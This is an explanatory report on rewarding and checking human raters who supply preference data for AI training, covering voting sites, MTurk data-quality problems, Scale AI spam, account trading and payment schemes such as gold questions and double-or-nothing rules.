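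Yupp announced on March 31, 2026 that it was closing, less than a year after its launch. TelecomLive's *A16z-backed Yupp AI shuts down operations; here is why* reports that Gupta blamed a failure to find a strong enough product-market fit. Nico adds that developers were spending more on experts and less on the opinions of ordinary users, and that interest was shifting from chatbots to AI agents that carry out tasks. Many users also seem to have tired of comparing answers once the novelty wore off.

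None of these reasons implies that the votes were bad. Several AI developers had paid for the data, but they may have bought it to find out whether it was good. The case suggests that a company can attract many voters for a few dollars an hour or less and still struggle to sell their votes.

### Midjourney's daily contest

Midjourney, whose software generates images from written descriptions, rewards votes with its own product. In Midjourney's *Complete Tasks*, users choose the more attractive of two images, sometimes to help tune a new version of the model. Each day, the top 2,000 raters win an hour of priority processing, called "Fast" time. The hour expires after 30 days and is available only to subscribers. People who complete surveys, by contrast, are guaranteed their reward.

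A prize that only subscribers can use has an advantage over cash, because it is useless to people who do not want the product. Yupp's credits had the same advantage until users could exchange them for money. Midjourney's users have another reason to choose carefully. Some of the rating tasks adjust the software to their own taste, so a person who clicks at random will get worse images later. In tasks that only help tune a new model, a careless vote mostly harms other people.

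Midjourney does not explain what makes someone a "top" rater, but the ranking appears to depend on the number of ratings. When Midjourney brought the prize back after a break, its announcement, *New Style Refs and the return of free GPU hours*, listed the keys to press to rate fastest. The company also asked users to take the ratings seriously and warned that using bots or pressing random buttons could get them banned.

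A contest like this affects people very differently depending on how much they would have rated anyway. Suppose the number of ratings needed to win each day has a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 50, and a user values the free hour at $2. One more rating is then worth $2 times the chance that it brings the user's total up to the number needed to win.

| Ratings so far | Chance of having won | Value of one more rating |
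|---|---|---|
| 200 | Almost 0% | Almost nothing |
| 400 | 2% | 0.2 cents |
| 500 | 50% | 1.6 cents |
| 600 | 98% | 0.2 cents |
| 800 | Almost 100% | Almost nothing |

A user who normally rates 20 pairs will probably ignore the contest, and one who rates 800 for fun would have won anyway. The prize mainly motivates people who expect to finish near the cut-off. It may also persuade someone starting from zero to set aside time for all 600 ratings, but only if they can rate quickly. At ten seconds a pair, 600 ratings take an hour and 40 minutes, so the $2 prize works out at $1.20 an hour. At two seconds a pair, they take 20 minutes, which works out at $6 an hour.

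A contest can reward haste more strongly than a piece rate does. A piece rate pays a careful rater for each judgment, but in a contest with a fixed number of prizes, hurried raters and bots raise the cut-off for winning, and a careful rater who falls short receives nothing. If careful raters then give up, more of the prizes go to those who click fastest.

The pseudonymous writer gwern made 5,445 comparisons on Midjourney in about a week, or almost 780 a day, and found it easy to reach the daily top group. This suggests that the cut-off was low at the time. If so, the contest put little pressure on the top raters. Gwern took part out of curiosity and to teach the software a personal taste, so the free hour may have had nothing to do with how many comparisons gwern made.

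After many ratings on Midjourney, gwern had to make a deliberate effort not to choose the glossier but less original image, and thought it would be easier to be careful if the site asked for fewer ratings. Midjourney had inserted attention checks, which are simple questions that can catch people who click at random without looking. Gwern passed dozens of them and came to find them insulting. Someone who always picks the glossier image would probably still pass.

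Many of the comparisons also seemed pointless to gwern, such as a photograph of a swimsuit model against an abstract painting. If a model can already predict a choice with 95% confidence, the answer provides only 0.29 bits of information on average, compared with one bit for an even choice. Gwern felt that the ratings after the first 400 or so had added little. Another user in the same discussion had rated about 2,000 images and was pleased with how well the software had learned their taste. Neither of these individual accounts measures how the contest affected the quality of votes.

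A contest that counts ratings gives the same credit for an obvious choice as for a close one, so contestants gain nothing by thinking about the close one. A company can at least choose which pairs people see. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a ranking of chatbots based on users' votes, in which the system favors pairs of models that have received too few comparisons.

Heavy raters also have more influence over the result. Suppose 50,000 casual users cast five votes each and 2,000 contestants cast 500 each, all honestly and carefully. The contestants are fewer than 4% of the voters but supply 80% of the votes. If 70% of them prefer bright colors and only 40% of the casual users do, bright colors win 64% of the votes, even though about 59% of the voters prefer something else.

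One remedy is to limit how much each person can contribute. When collecting 1,242 comparisons of language model answers, Toloka, a data-labeling company, limited each rater to 30 tasks a day because some people were completing far more than others. The company could instead accept every vote and give each person equal weight when training the model. Both methods reduce the influence of contestants, but they also lose some of the benefit of the extra votes that the prizes were meant to attract.

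A contest could rank people by quality instead, but the company would need a way to measure it. Counting the attention checks each user passed would not be enough, since most attentive users pass all of them. Even with a good measure, the prize would do little to motivate people who felt sure of winning or losing. A guaranteed reward for a modest number of careful votes, like the one Midjourney offers for surveys, gives more users a reason to take part without encouraging anyone to cast 500 votes in a day.

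### Bounties and tips

Yupp and Midjourney set the rewards themselves, whereas Google Answers, which ran from 2002 to 2006, let the people asking questions decide what to pay. They posted a question with a price between $2 and $200, which worked much like a bounty, and one of several hundred approved researchers could claim it by writing an answer. The asker could then add a tip, depending on what they thought of the answer.

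*Knowledge Market Design* (2010), by Chen, Ho and Kim, reports a field experiment on the service. They posted real questions with different rewards and had the answers assessed for quality. Higher rewards produced longer answers but not better ones. Researchers with better reputations wrote better answers.

*Predictors of Answer Quality in Online Q&A Sites* (2008), by Harper, Raban and colleagues, is more favorable to higher prices. The team asked questions on Google Answers and on several free sites, and found that answers were usually better on Google Answers and that paying more led to better answers. The two teams used different questions and prices, so the effect of a higher price may depend on the starting price. Raising a token sum may persuade a capable researcher to take the question, but if the price was already fair, the same researcher may only write more.

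Length is a poor guide to the quality of preference data too. A company that pays users more for explaining their votes should expect longer explanations, but these may prove little, since some people in Wu's experiment defended choices they had never made. Unlike a voting site, Google Answers also had buyers who could read the work and judge its quality.

Bounties suit work whose result the buyer can confirm. A developer could offer $50 for a question that makes a chatbot invent a legal case, because someone can look the case up. The developer should pay only for confirmed faults, because paying per box in the planet-hunting experiment encouraged false reports. A preference can't be confirmed this way. If the developer paid only for votes that matched an expected answer, users would be rewarded for guessing what the developer expected.

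Tips can improve work when workers know whether the asker has tipped before. Regner studied tipping on Google Answers in *Social Preferences? Google Answers!* (2014). The site's researchers, who answered the questions, seemed to put more effort into questions from people who had tipped in the past and less into questions from people known not to tip. Promising a tip was therefore most useful to askers who had already kept such promises. Some askers appeared to tip out of gratitude, while frequent users also had a reputation to protect.

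It is unclear who would tip a user for a preference vote. The model's future users benefit most but never see the vote, and the developer who does see it usually can't tell whether the voter took care. An unannounced bonus for users with a long record of consistent votes would come closest to a tip, though it would also reward anyone who consistently picked the longer answer.

No published study appears to have tested tips for preference votes. A company with many users could test them by randomly assigning users to receive no reward, a fixed credit for each vote, or an occasional tip they weren't promised. It would need to track how many people in each group voted, and could use repeated pairs and planted errors to measure how carefully they voted, as in a pilot with paid raters.

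## What went wrong on Mechanical Turk and on paid AI training platforms?

In the summer of 2018, social scientists who ran surveys on Mechanical Turk (MTurk) began to see many more nonsensical answers. *The shape of and solutions to the MTurk quality crisis* (Kennedy, Clifford and colleagues, 2020) traced much of the trouble to people outside the United States who took surveys meant for Americans, often hiding their location by connecting through a rented server. It found little sign of the bots that some had suspected.

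Surveys resemble preference data in that buyers usually pay a flat fee for each response and that most questions have no right answer to check responses against.

### Hidden locations and bad answers

Kennedy and colleagues looked up the IP addresses of 24,930 respondents to 38 surveys run since 2013. The surveys were open only to US workers with at least 95% of their past work approved. In the summer and fall of 2018, about 20% of respondents were abroad or hiding their location. The share had already passed 15% in April 2015, before people raised the alarm about the problem.

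The researchers then ran two surveys with five checks for bad answers. For example, they asked for a birth year at the start and an age at the end. They also asked people to describe the main task in a few words, and one bad answer was "NICE".

| | August 2018 | September 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | $0.75 | $2.00 |
| People who finished | 576 | 1,440 |
| Share abroad or hiding their location | 17% | 26% |
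| Failed a check: apparently in the US | 2.8% | 8.6% |
| Failed a check: hiding their location | 23.9% | 48.2% |
| Failed a check: openly abroad | 32.0% | 31.9% |

In August, people who were abroad or hiding their location made up a sixth of the sample but gave about two-thirds of the bad responses. The September survey paid more and got worse answers, but the researchers had also dropped a rule that workers must have completed at least 100 tasks, so the higher fee was not necessarily to blame.

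People who hid their location spent an average of 135 seconds on four questions about US politics, compared with 30 seconds for ordinary respondents, but got fewer right. Kennedy and colleagues suspect that they were looking up the answers to pass as Americans. If so, they put far more effort into the questions that might expose them than into the rest.

The August survey also included an experiment in which people judged characters from short descriptions. Including the suspicious respondents made the measured effects about 13% smaller but did not change the experiment's overall conclusions. By the same arithmetic as in the coin-flip model, a researcher would need about 32% more responses (1/0.871²) to make up for the smaller effects.

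Pay gives workers abroad an obvious motive to hide their location. Of the foreign respondents whose location was visible, about 18% were in Venezuela and 12% in India. The Monkey Cage's *How the Venezuelan economic crisis is undermining social science research* (2018) links the Venezuelan accounts to the country's economic collapse, with inflation heading towards one million percent. A fee of $0.75 was worth far more there than in the United States. The article also describes an online discussion of how a relative in the US could open an account for someone abroad.

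Buyers on MTurk had been paying flat fees for years before quality fell, so the form of payment can't explain the timing. In a 2020 paper, Chmielewski and Kucker compared samples from before, during and after the summer of 2018. During that summer, and to some extent afterwards, more people failed validity checks, a standard personality test became less reliable, and well-established findings failed to replicate. Different people were answering, or people were answering less carefully. Under the flat fee, they earned the same for a bad response as for a good one.

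### The same fee on three platforms

Chmielewski and Kucker found that screening out people who failed checks reduced the damage, but by 2024 ordinary screening no longer seemed to be enough. In *Why you shouldn't trust data collected on MTurk*, Kay (2025) gave people 27 pairs of contradictory statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". People who agree with one statement in a pair should tend to disagree with the other, so the answers should be negatively correlated.

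Kay ran the survey on MTurk and two competing sites, Prolific and Connect, and paid everyone $1.15, or about $8 an hour. Of the 27 pairs of opposite statements, 21 had a clear negative correlation on Connect, and 23 did on Prolific. On MTurk, 26 had a clear positive correlation. People there who said they were talkative also tended to say they were quiet.

Random clicking would have pushed these correlations towards zero. Kay's explanation for the reversal is that careless people tend to give the same or nearly the same answer to many questions in a row, much as a careless rater might always choose the longer response.

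Recruiting workers with good records did not help. Kay repeated the survey with 600 MTurk workers who had completed more than 500 tasks and had an approval rate above 95%, and again 26 pairs had a positive correlation. Kay then removed everyone who answered too fast, gave the same response to more than half the items in a row, or failed at least two of four attention checks. This excluded 61% of the experienced workers, compared with 47% of the unrestricted sample. Seven pairs still had a clear positive correlation.

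A high approval rate may mean little because buyers approve careless work. Cohen, Lempert and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation* that academic researchers are generally expected to pay everyone who finishes a study, whatever the quality of their answers. Ho and colleagues suggested that workers on a flat fee take some care because they fear rejection. If buyers almost never reject work, that fear should fade, and a good record mainly shows that someone has submitted a lot of work.

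The fee was the same on all three sites, so it can't fully explain the bad data on MTurk. But Kay could not assign people to platforms at random, and the platforms' usual pay may affect who stays on them. Prolific requires buyers to pay at least $8 an hour and Connect at least $6.50, while a task on MTurk can pay one cent. Prolific and Connect also screen their members regularly. Kay's results can't separate the effects of better usual pay and better screening.

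Other comparisons also favor Prolific, though attention checks alone can make the two platforms look fairly similar. In *Evaluating mobile-based data collection for crowdsourcing behavioral research* (2025), people on MTurk passed an average of 2.28 out of three attention checks, and people on Prolific passed 2.79. The gap was much wider on a scale designed to catch improbable answers, which runs from 0 (best) to 44 (worst). People on MTurk averaged 20.8, and people on Prolific averaged 2.1.

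Cheap responses can therefore cost more once the unusable ones are excluded. Kay cites *Data quality in online human-subjects research* (2023), which put the cost of one high-quality respondent at $4.36 on MTurk and $1.90 on Prolific, assuming the same basic pay on both. At those rates, a buyer could more than double the fee on Prolific and still pay less for each usable response than on MTurk.

Some researchers dispute that MTurk itself is the problem. An earlier study found only 2.6% of its MTurk participants usable, but Cuskley and Sulik (2024) argue in *The burden for high quality online data collection lies with researchers* that this figure was unusually low and that researchers often misunderstand how to use the site. Shimoni and Axelrod (2025), in *Assessing the quality and reliability of the Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) data*, tested more than 1,300 participants and found that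 "master" workers, whom Amazon selects for good performance, almost never missed an attention check and showed no tendency to repeat the same answer. Kay did not test master workers, so the two results are compatible.

CloudResearch, a company that sells access to screened workers, assessed about 165,000 MTurk workers and blocked about 65,000 of them for low quality, according to *Evaluating CloudResearch’s Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality* (Hauser, Moss and colleagues, 2023). The remaining 100,000 or so could work for the same flat fees without causing the same problems.

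A good pool can also change quickly even when pay stays the same. Cohen and colleagues report that in July 2021 a blogger recommended Prolific to her audience, mostly young women, as a way to make money. So many of them joined that they distorted the makeup of the site's samples.

### Workers who hand the task to a chatbot

After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, crowd workers could use it to finish tasks faster. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) asked people on MTurk to summarize research abstracts. The researchers recorded keystrokes to detect pasted text and trained a program to recognize summaries written by a language model. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model for the task.

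A larger follow-up, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, estimated the share at around 30% when workers had no instructions about using chatbots. Asking workers not to use them and disabling copy and paste cut the share by about half, but summaries from workers who had been asked not to use a chatbot contained less of the essential information. Both estimates date from 2023, when chatbots were much weaker, so the share in 2026 could be very different.

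Kay's survey offers newer but much less reliable evidence of chatbot use. When Kay asked people whether they were a large language model, 37% of the unrestricted MTurk sample answered "yes". Another 27% answered "English", apparently because they thought the question was about the language they spoke. Everyone on Connect answered "no", as did 92% of people on Prolific. These answers are good evidence that people on MTurk misread the question or didn't read it, but they don't show how many used a chatbot.

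A piece rate rewards any method that makes a task faster, and a chatbot can generate in seconds a summary that takes a person ten minutes to write. A chatbot saves less time on a comparison, since a rater can just click an answer without reading. But a rater who fears hidden checks might paste both answers into a chatbot and copy its choice. The judgments would look sensible, and the developer would have no written text to examine. The developer would then get the chatbot's preferences instead of human ones, with the same bias repeated across every rater who used it.

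### Scale AI's program for Google

In June 2025, the business magazine Inc. published Sam Blum's investigation into "Bulba Experts", a Scale AI program to train Google's AI systems with the help of specialists. Scale AI had earlier helped OpenAI recruit raters for InstructGPT. Landymore recounts the findings in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*. According to internal documents, contributors flooded the program with spam between March 2023 and April 2024. Spam here meant gibberish, incorrect information and explanations generated by GPT models.

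Former contractors told Inc. that many spammers were paid because there were too few people to catch them. Some of those who were caught came back by disguising their location. A former manager on Remotasks, one of Scale's work platforms, said that projects requiring particular degrees had no procedure for checking that workers had them. The manager also recalled that the team that assigned workers once added 800 spammers to one group. ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025) quotes a former contributor from the Inc. article, who said there was "no authentication at the beginning".

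Scale's spokesperson, Joe Osborne, said the story was full of inaccuracies and that the documents showed the company had safeguards to remove spam before customers received any data. Both accounts could be partly true, since Scale could have paid for bad work and then discarded it. The published evidence doesn't establish how much spam, if any, reached Google's models.

These accounts also don't specify whether Scale paid the Bulba contributors by the task or by the hour. Remotasks did pay by the task on some projects. The Tynan Files, a newsletter, quotes a Washington Post report that pay rates plunged in 2021, from $10 a task to less than one cent for Filipino workers on some projects. Scale AI's *Scale and Remotasks* describes the platform as flexible gig work and says the company reviews pay every quarter, accounting for local living costs. But a worker labeling images in the Philippines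 and a supposed expert training Google's chatbot may have been paid on quite different terms.

The spam is therefore weak evidence against piece rates. Someone paid $2 a task can profit by submitting a lot of gibberish, but so can someone paid $20 an hour who stays logged in and submits just enough of it. Either can go on for months if nobody reads the work. The documents also seem to describe written work, where gibberish is much easier for a reviewer to spot than a careless choice between two answers.

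Scale's countermeasures did not always target careless people. According to Landymore, staff received memos with instructions to reject or remove contributors from certain countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, based on a Business Insider investigation, describes spreadsheets in which some workers were marked as "cheating" and others as mistakenly banned. Such errors give raters less reason to work carefully. If a company bans 40% of careless raters and no careful ones, working carefully raises a rater's chance of staying by 40 percentage points. If it also bans 15% of the careful ones, the gain falls to 25 points. If it bans a whole country, careful workers there are no more likely to stay than careless ones.

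### The trade in rater accounts

People excluded from a platform, or offered low rates on it, may try to work through somebody else's account. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a market on Facebook and WhatsApp for such accounts. Most of the advertisements the reporters found were for accounts on Outlier, another platform owned by Scale, but sellers also offered accounts on Prolific and other sites.

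Outlier pays different rates in different countries, which makes an account from a rich country valuable. Some owners sell their accounts. Others hire a "tasker" abroad to do the work and share the earnings. To hide the tasker's location, they route the connection through a home in the account's country, which is harder to detect than a commercial server.

The reporters posed as both buyers and sellers. A man with a Kenyan phone number asked one of them for Spanish identity details and began registering an Outlier account in that name. He said he set up ten such accounts a day. The reporters stopped when Outlier asked for a photo ID, so they did not learn whether the account would have passed that check.

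Another seller asked $70 for an account that supposedly paid $35 an hour. Once he had the money, he asked for another $30, got it, then demanded $50 more and never delivered the account. Some sellers are clearly defrauding would-be workers, and sellers' claims about this market deserve little trust. But several taskers showed the reporters evidence of recent work, and one who claimed to run a team complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts.

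The $35 rate suggests that at least one of these accounts paid by the hour, although the only source for it is a man who was lying about the sale. AlgorithmWatch does not describe the terms of the other accounts. A pay gap between countries would give raters the same reason to want a foreign account whether they were paid by the hour or per judgment. For example, if a comparison paid $2 in Spain and 20 cents in Kenya, a Kenyan rater could earn more per comparison with a Spanish account.

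Sharing an account also weakens any incentive the buyer offers. When the reporters advertised for taskers, they offered 40% of the earnings, and one applicant said that a Canadian owner was already giving him 50%. At 40% of $35 an hour, the tasker gets $14 and the account owner gets $21 without doing the work. A $10 bonus for careful work is worth only $4 to the tasker, so the buyer would need to offer $25 for the tasker to get $10.

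Taskers can still have good reasons to be careful. The one with the Canadian account told the reporters that good work was the way to keep accounts from being suspended. Another specialized in mathematics, where a false location may do little harm, because a Kenyan mathematician working under a Spanish name may find the error in a proof as well as anyone in Spain. The harm is greater if the developer wants to know which answer Spanish users prefer, because even careful judgments would then reflect the wrong people's preferences.

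Excluding countries may have helped create this market. AlgorithmWatch suggests that many taskers are Kenyan because Remotasks employed large numbers of people in Kenya before leaving in March 2024. Those workers had the skills and experience but could no longer use them legitimately.

Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass an identity check and that it investigates suspicious accounts. By late 2026, critics were complaining that it checked too much. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026), relaying a Reuters report, describes complaints that the privacy group noyb filed in four European countries in October. They allege that up to 19 trackers record Outlier workers' keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds, and that workers must repeatedly submit identity documents and videos of their faces. Scale had not responded when Reuters published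 its report. In an earlier Eastern Eye article, a source defended Scale's monitoring tools as a way to pay people accurately, which would make most sense for work paid by the hour.

### Separating pay from the other causes

In all of these cases, several things went wrong at once. The example below shows how the form of pay interacts with two of the other problems, slow review and weak identity checks. Suppose a platform eventually bans a rater for guessing, but the rater keeps the money and opens a new account. As in the earlier example, a careful rater completes 60 comparisons an hour at $0.10 each and a hurried one completes 360. The table shows hourly earnings after paying for replacement accounts.

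| Rater | $0.10 per comparison | $20 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Careful, never banned | $6 | $20 |
| Guesses, banned every 2 hours, new accounts free | $36 | $20 |
| Guesses, banned every 2 hours, new accounts $70 | $1 | −$15 |
| Guesses, banned every 10 hours, new accounts $70 | $29 | $13 |

With free accounts, bans have no effect under either piece rates or hourly wages. When an account costs $70, guessing at a piece rate pays less than careful work only if bans come quickly. So the same fee per comparison can attract guessers to one platform and not to another. An hourly wage does better in this example because guessing pays the same as careful work, though it takes less effort. That advantage disappears if one person can log in to three accounts at once and collect $60 an hour.

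Low pay is a separate problem from pay per task. Some Remotasks workers were still paid by the task as rates collapsed, so their labels could have shown how much the amount of pay matters. But the published accounts cover what the workers earned, not whether their labels got worse. Kay's survey shows only that $1.15 was enough to get sensible answers from people on two other platforms.

Poor training can lower the quality of work under any pay system. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes John, a British AI trainer on $15 an hour. Over three months he did about 36 hours of paid work and 12 hours of unpaid training, which lowered his effective wage to $11.25 an hour. Because he was paid by the hour, he had no reason to hurry through the tasks. But his training was unpaid, so he would have earned more per hour by skimming the instructions.

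## Can hidden test questions make careful rating pay?

A platform can't reward careful raters or ban those who guess until it can tell them apart. The usual tool is a gold question, an item whose answer the buyer already knows, mixed in with the ordinary items. An attention check, such as an item with instructions to click a particular answer, is an easier version of the same test.

If raters can't tell which items are test questions, they have to treat every item as a possible test. A bonus for doing well on ten test questions can then give them a reason to rate a whole batch of a hundred items carefully.

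### How large the bonus must be

Suppose a rater is paid $0.10 for each of 100 comparisons. As in the earlier example, careful judgments take 60 seconds each instead of 10. Judging all 100 carefully adds about 83 minutes, in which the rater could earn $16.67 elsewhere at $12 an hour.

Ten of the comparisons are gold questions, and the rater earns a bonus for getting at least eight right. A careful rater who gets each one right with probability 0.9 earns it 93% of the time, and a guesser earns it 5% of the time. Rating carefully raises the chance of a bonus by 87.5 percentage points, so it pays only if the bonus is more than $16.67 / 0.875 = $19.05.

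| Gold questions | Pass mark | Careful rater passes | Guesser passes | Smallest bonus that makes care pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 92% | 19% | $22.80 |
| 10 | 8 | 93% | 5% | $19.05 |
| 20 | 16 | 96% | 0.6% | $17.53 |
| 50 | 40 | 99% | Almost never | $16.82 |

The first few gold questions help most. Going from 10 to 20 saves the buyer about 94 cents in bonuses per careful rater, but the extra judgments cost another $1 and add nothing to the data. No number of gold questions can bring the bonus below $16.67, the cost of the care itself.

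With ten gold questions, the buyer pays a careful rater an average of $27.71 for 90 useful comparisons, or 31 cents each instead of 10. In the coin-flip model of carelessness, the higher price is worth paying only if raters would otherwise judge fewer than about 57% of pairs properly.

The example also assumes that the rater can't do more than 100 comparisons. A rater who used the time saved by hurrying to do more hurried comparisons would make another $50, and the bonus would have to exceed $57. Limiting how many comparisons each person can do therefore allows a much smaller bonus to make careful rating pay.

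### Why raters ease off towards the pass mark

Raters can also judge some pairs properly and guess on the rest. Suppose the pass mark is 80%, and a rater gets 90% of gold questions right when judging properly and 50% when guessing. Judging three-quarters of the pairs properly will then give an average score of 80% (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5). The rater needs to judge more than that properly only to avoid failing by bad luck, and the longer the test, the smaller this extra margin can be.

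The next table shows the share of pairs a rater would judge carefully to earn the most after subtracting the cost of their time. One comparison in ten is a hidden test question, the pass mark stays at 80%, and the bonus is always one and a half times the cost of judging every pair carefully.

| Comparisons | Gold questions | Share judged properly | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 100% | 93% |
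| 1,000 | 100 | 92% | 98% |
| 4,000 | 400 | 85% | 99% |

The longer test measures care more accurately, but raters take less care when they face it. The buyer can respond by raising the pass mark. In the last row, raising it from 320 to 346 out of 400 would make full care worthwhile again. But if the mark is close to the best that careful raters can achieve, some of them will fail too.

In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues calculate how much this behavior costs the buyer. They compare the buyer's payoff with what it would be if the buyer could see quality directly, and work out how fast the gap closes as the number of checked judgments, n, grows.

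They argue that a little more care helps a rater most when the rater is close to the pass mark. A rater far above the mark will pass anyway, so extra care adds almost nothing. Raters therefore stop slightly above the mark, where the gain from a little more care equals the effort it takes. As the number of test questions, n, grows, this safety margin shrinks in proportion to √(log n / n), and the chance of failing shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n). If raters kept up the same effort however long the test was, that chance would fall exponentially.

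Liu and colleagues assume that raters dislike uncertain pay, so the buyer has to compensate them for the risk of losing the bonus through bad luck. As a result, the buyer's loss also shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n). In their golden-questions paper, they extend this result to other measures of quality, including numerical scores.

If pay rises steadily with the score, raters have no pass mark that they could meet with less effort. The buyer's loss then shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of checks, and Liu and colleagues prove that no other contract can make it shrink faster in their model. Increasing the number of checks from 100 to 10,000 would cut the loss to a hundredth with steadily rising pay, but only to about a fourteenth with a pass-or-fail bonus.

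These rates apply when n is large and depend on the assumption about risk. If raters care only about their average pay, steadily rising pay achieves the ideal result with any number of checks. Liu and colleagues also assume that the buyer can set the fixed part of the pay as low as necessary, which may not be possible on a small job.

In the ten-question example, a careful rater gets four more gold questions right than a guesser, so the buyer would have to pay at least $4.17 for each right answer. A guesser would then earn an average bonus of $20.83, more than the buyer could recover by cutting the basic fee, which is only $10 in total. One compromise is to pay $4.92 for each right answer after the fifth. A careful rater would then earn an average bonus of $19.70 and a guesser $3.03.

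### Double or nothing

Some payment rules are designed to give guessers as little as possible. Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, let workers skip questions and base their pay on a few hidden gold ones. Their rule is:

pay = minimum + (maximum − minimum) × T^G × (the scores on the G gold questions, multiplied together)

On each gold question, a right answer scores 1/T, a skip scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0, where T is the confidence below which the buyer would rather have no answer. With T = ½, three gold questions and a maximum of 80 cents, the reward starts at 10 cents. Each right answer doubles it, a skip leaves it unchanged, and any wrong answer reduces it to zero.

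If a worker is sure of an answer with probability p, giving it multiplies their expected pay by p/T, where T is the threshold, while skipping leaves it unchanged. Answering therefore raises expected pay only when p is greater than T. In a choice between two answers, a threshold of ½ would never make anyone skip, because the likelier answer always has at least a 50% chance of being right. With T = 0.75, answering would cut expected pay by a fifth for someone who is 60% sure and raise it by a fifth for someone who is 90% sure.

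Shah and Zhou prove that this is the only rule that makes workers skip at the right point and pays the minimum to anyone whose attempted gold answers are all wrong. It also pays random guessers less than any other rule that makes workers skip at the right point. With three gold questions with two options each and a maximum payment of 80 cents, a guesser earns 10 cents on average, compared with 40 cents under a rule that adds up the rewards for each question.

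A worker who skips every question still earns something, 34 cents in this example if T is 0.75. Shah and Zhou show that no payment rule can avoid this, because people who are unsure of every answer would have no reason to skip if skipping everything paid only the minimum.

The rule can leave careful raters with nothing. In the earlier example, with ten gold questions and T = 0.75, the top prize would have to be about $57 to make careful judging pay better than skipping everything. A rater who answered every question with 90% accuracy would win it about 35% of the time and otherwise get nothing, so raters who dislike risk might refuse the job.

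Shah and Zhou tested the rule on Mechanical Turk with nine tasks, ranging from labeling images to transcribing speech. For each task, 35 workers earned a fixed amount per right answer, 35 worked under the skipping rule, and 35 used a version that also asked how confident they were. When workers could skip questions, they made far fewer errors on the ones they answered, and the total cost was similar or lower.

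Some of this improvement would come from workers skipping hard questions, even if they took no more care. But when Shah and Zhou combined workers' answers by majority vote on the five multiple-choice tasks, the skipping rule also gave fewer errors in most cases, often half as many or fewer. They call the experiments preliminary because people who see a rule for only a few minutes may not fully understand it.

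All nine tasks had right answers. With preference data, the same rule would encourage raters to skip close pairs, which are the ones buyers most want them to judge. A rater can also be sure that they slightly prefer one response and still have no idea whether their choice matches the buyer's gold answer.

### Choosing gold pairs with a reward model

Liu and colleagues looked for candidate gold questions by selecting the preference pairs where a reward model's prediction was furthest from 50%. On most of the six public datasets they tried, the most confident tenth of predictions matched the recorded choices over 90% of the time. They suggest having experts review the candidates and using a few dozen to a hundred gold questions that look like the rest of the work.

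In a test of the method, 90 raters on Prolific chose the safer of two answers to troubling requests, such as how to smuggle weapons. Each rater judged nine pairs, including two gold pairs. The gold pairs were the two that the reward model was most certain about, and half of the raters saw them with an added instruction to select a particular answer. All raters could earn a bonus worth half the basic fee by getting both gold pairs right.

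Liu and colleagues then checked how often raters chose the expected answer on the other seven pairs.

| Type of gold question | Passed both | Failed at least one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the reward model | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| With an added instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the ordinary-looking gold pairs were better at identifying good raters. But they measured each rater's accuracy on only seven judgments, so one mistake lowers it by 14 points. With 45 raters per group, the four-point advantage they found probably has a standard error of at least five points.

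Some careful raters may also have failed the instructed questions, because the instruction appeared at the end of the user's request to the chatbot. One question was about making a former partner feel bad, and the instruction was to select an answer recommending public humiliation. A rater who mistook the instruction for part of the request and chose the safer answer, as the job required, would have lost the bonus.

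Every rater could earn the bonus, so the study shows how well gold questions detect careless raters, but not whether a bonus makes raters more careful.

### Easy pairs, majority taste and recognizable questions

Choosing pairs with obvious winners makes the test fairer but easier to pass without much care. Suppose a rater who skims each pair for ten seconds gets 85% of the gold questions right, and a careful rater gets 90%. The skimmer would pass the ten-question test 82% of the time, compared with 93% for the careful rater. The bonus would have to exceed $152 to make careful reading worth another $16.67.

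A skimmer could still do badly on the close pairs, where the buyer has no gold questions. A rater could also spend time only on pairs that look easy enough to be gold and guess on the rest. Harder gold questions help if they have a factual answer, as pairs with a planted error do.

On questions of taste, gold pairs penalize careful raters who disagree with the majority. A rater with unusual preferences who agrees with the expected answer 70% of the time would pass only 38% of the time. The bonus would have to be about $51 to make careful, honest judging worthwhile for them. At $20, they would do better to guess, or to work out what most people would choose and report that.

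Using a reward model to pick the gold pairs can make this worse. If earlier raters favored long answers, the model's confidence may be highest for pairs where one answer is much longer. The buyer would then pay new raters for repeating the old bias. Expert review could catch some of these pairs, though experts also have their own preferences.

Raters can also learn to recognize gold questions, because good ones are scarce and buyers reuse them. Suppose each rater judges ten gold questions drawn at random from a pool of 50, along with 90 ordinary pairs that no other rater sees. Two raters who compared their questions would find about two in common, and any they shared would be gold.

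Checco, Bates and Demartini (2018), in *All That Glitters Is Gold*, built a system that lets workers pool information in this way through a browser plug-in and a shared server. It could detect gold questions even when the buyer randomized them or generated them with a program. In their follow-up, *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, workers using the plug-in spent longer on the questions it identified as probably gold without neglecting the others, and the overall quality of their work rose. Workers who intended to cheat might behave differently.

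### Asking the same rater twice

A buyer can avoid imposing anyone else's taste by showing raters some pairs twice and checking whether they make the same choice. Liu and colleagues compare this with having an expert judge some of the same pairs. In their model, the chance of a match is:

½ + cη/2

As before, η is the share of pairs that the rater judges properly, while c measures how strongly a match indicates careful rating. For repeated pairs, c is 1 − δ, where δ is the chance that even a careful rater's second choice is effectively random. For expert review, c depends on how clear the pairs are and whether the expert and the rater have similar tastes. If each would choose answer A with probability 0.95, c is 0.81, and a careful rater matches the expert 90.5% of the time. At probability 0.7, c is only 0.16 and the match rate is 58%. A guesser matches the expert half the time in both cases.

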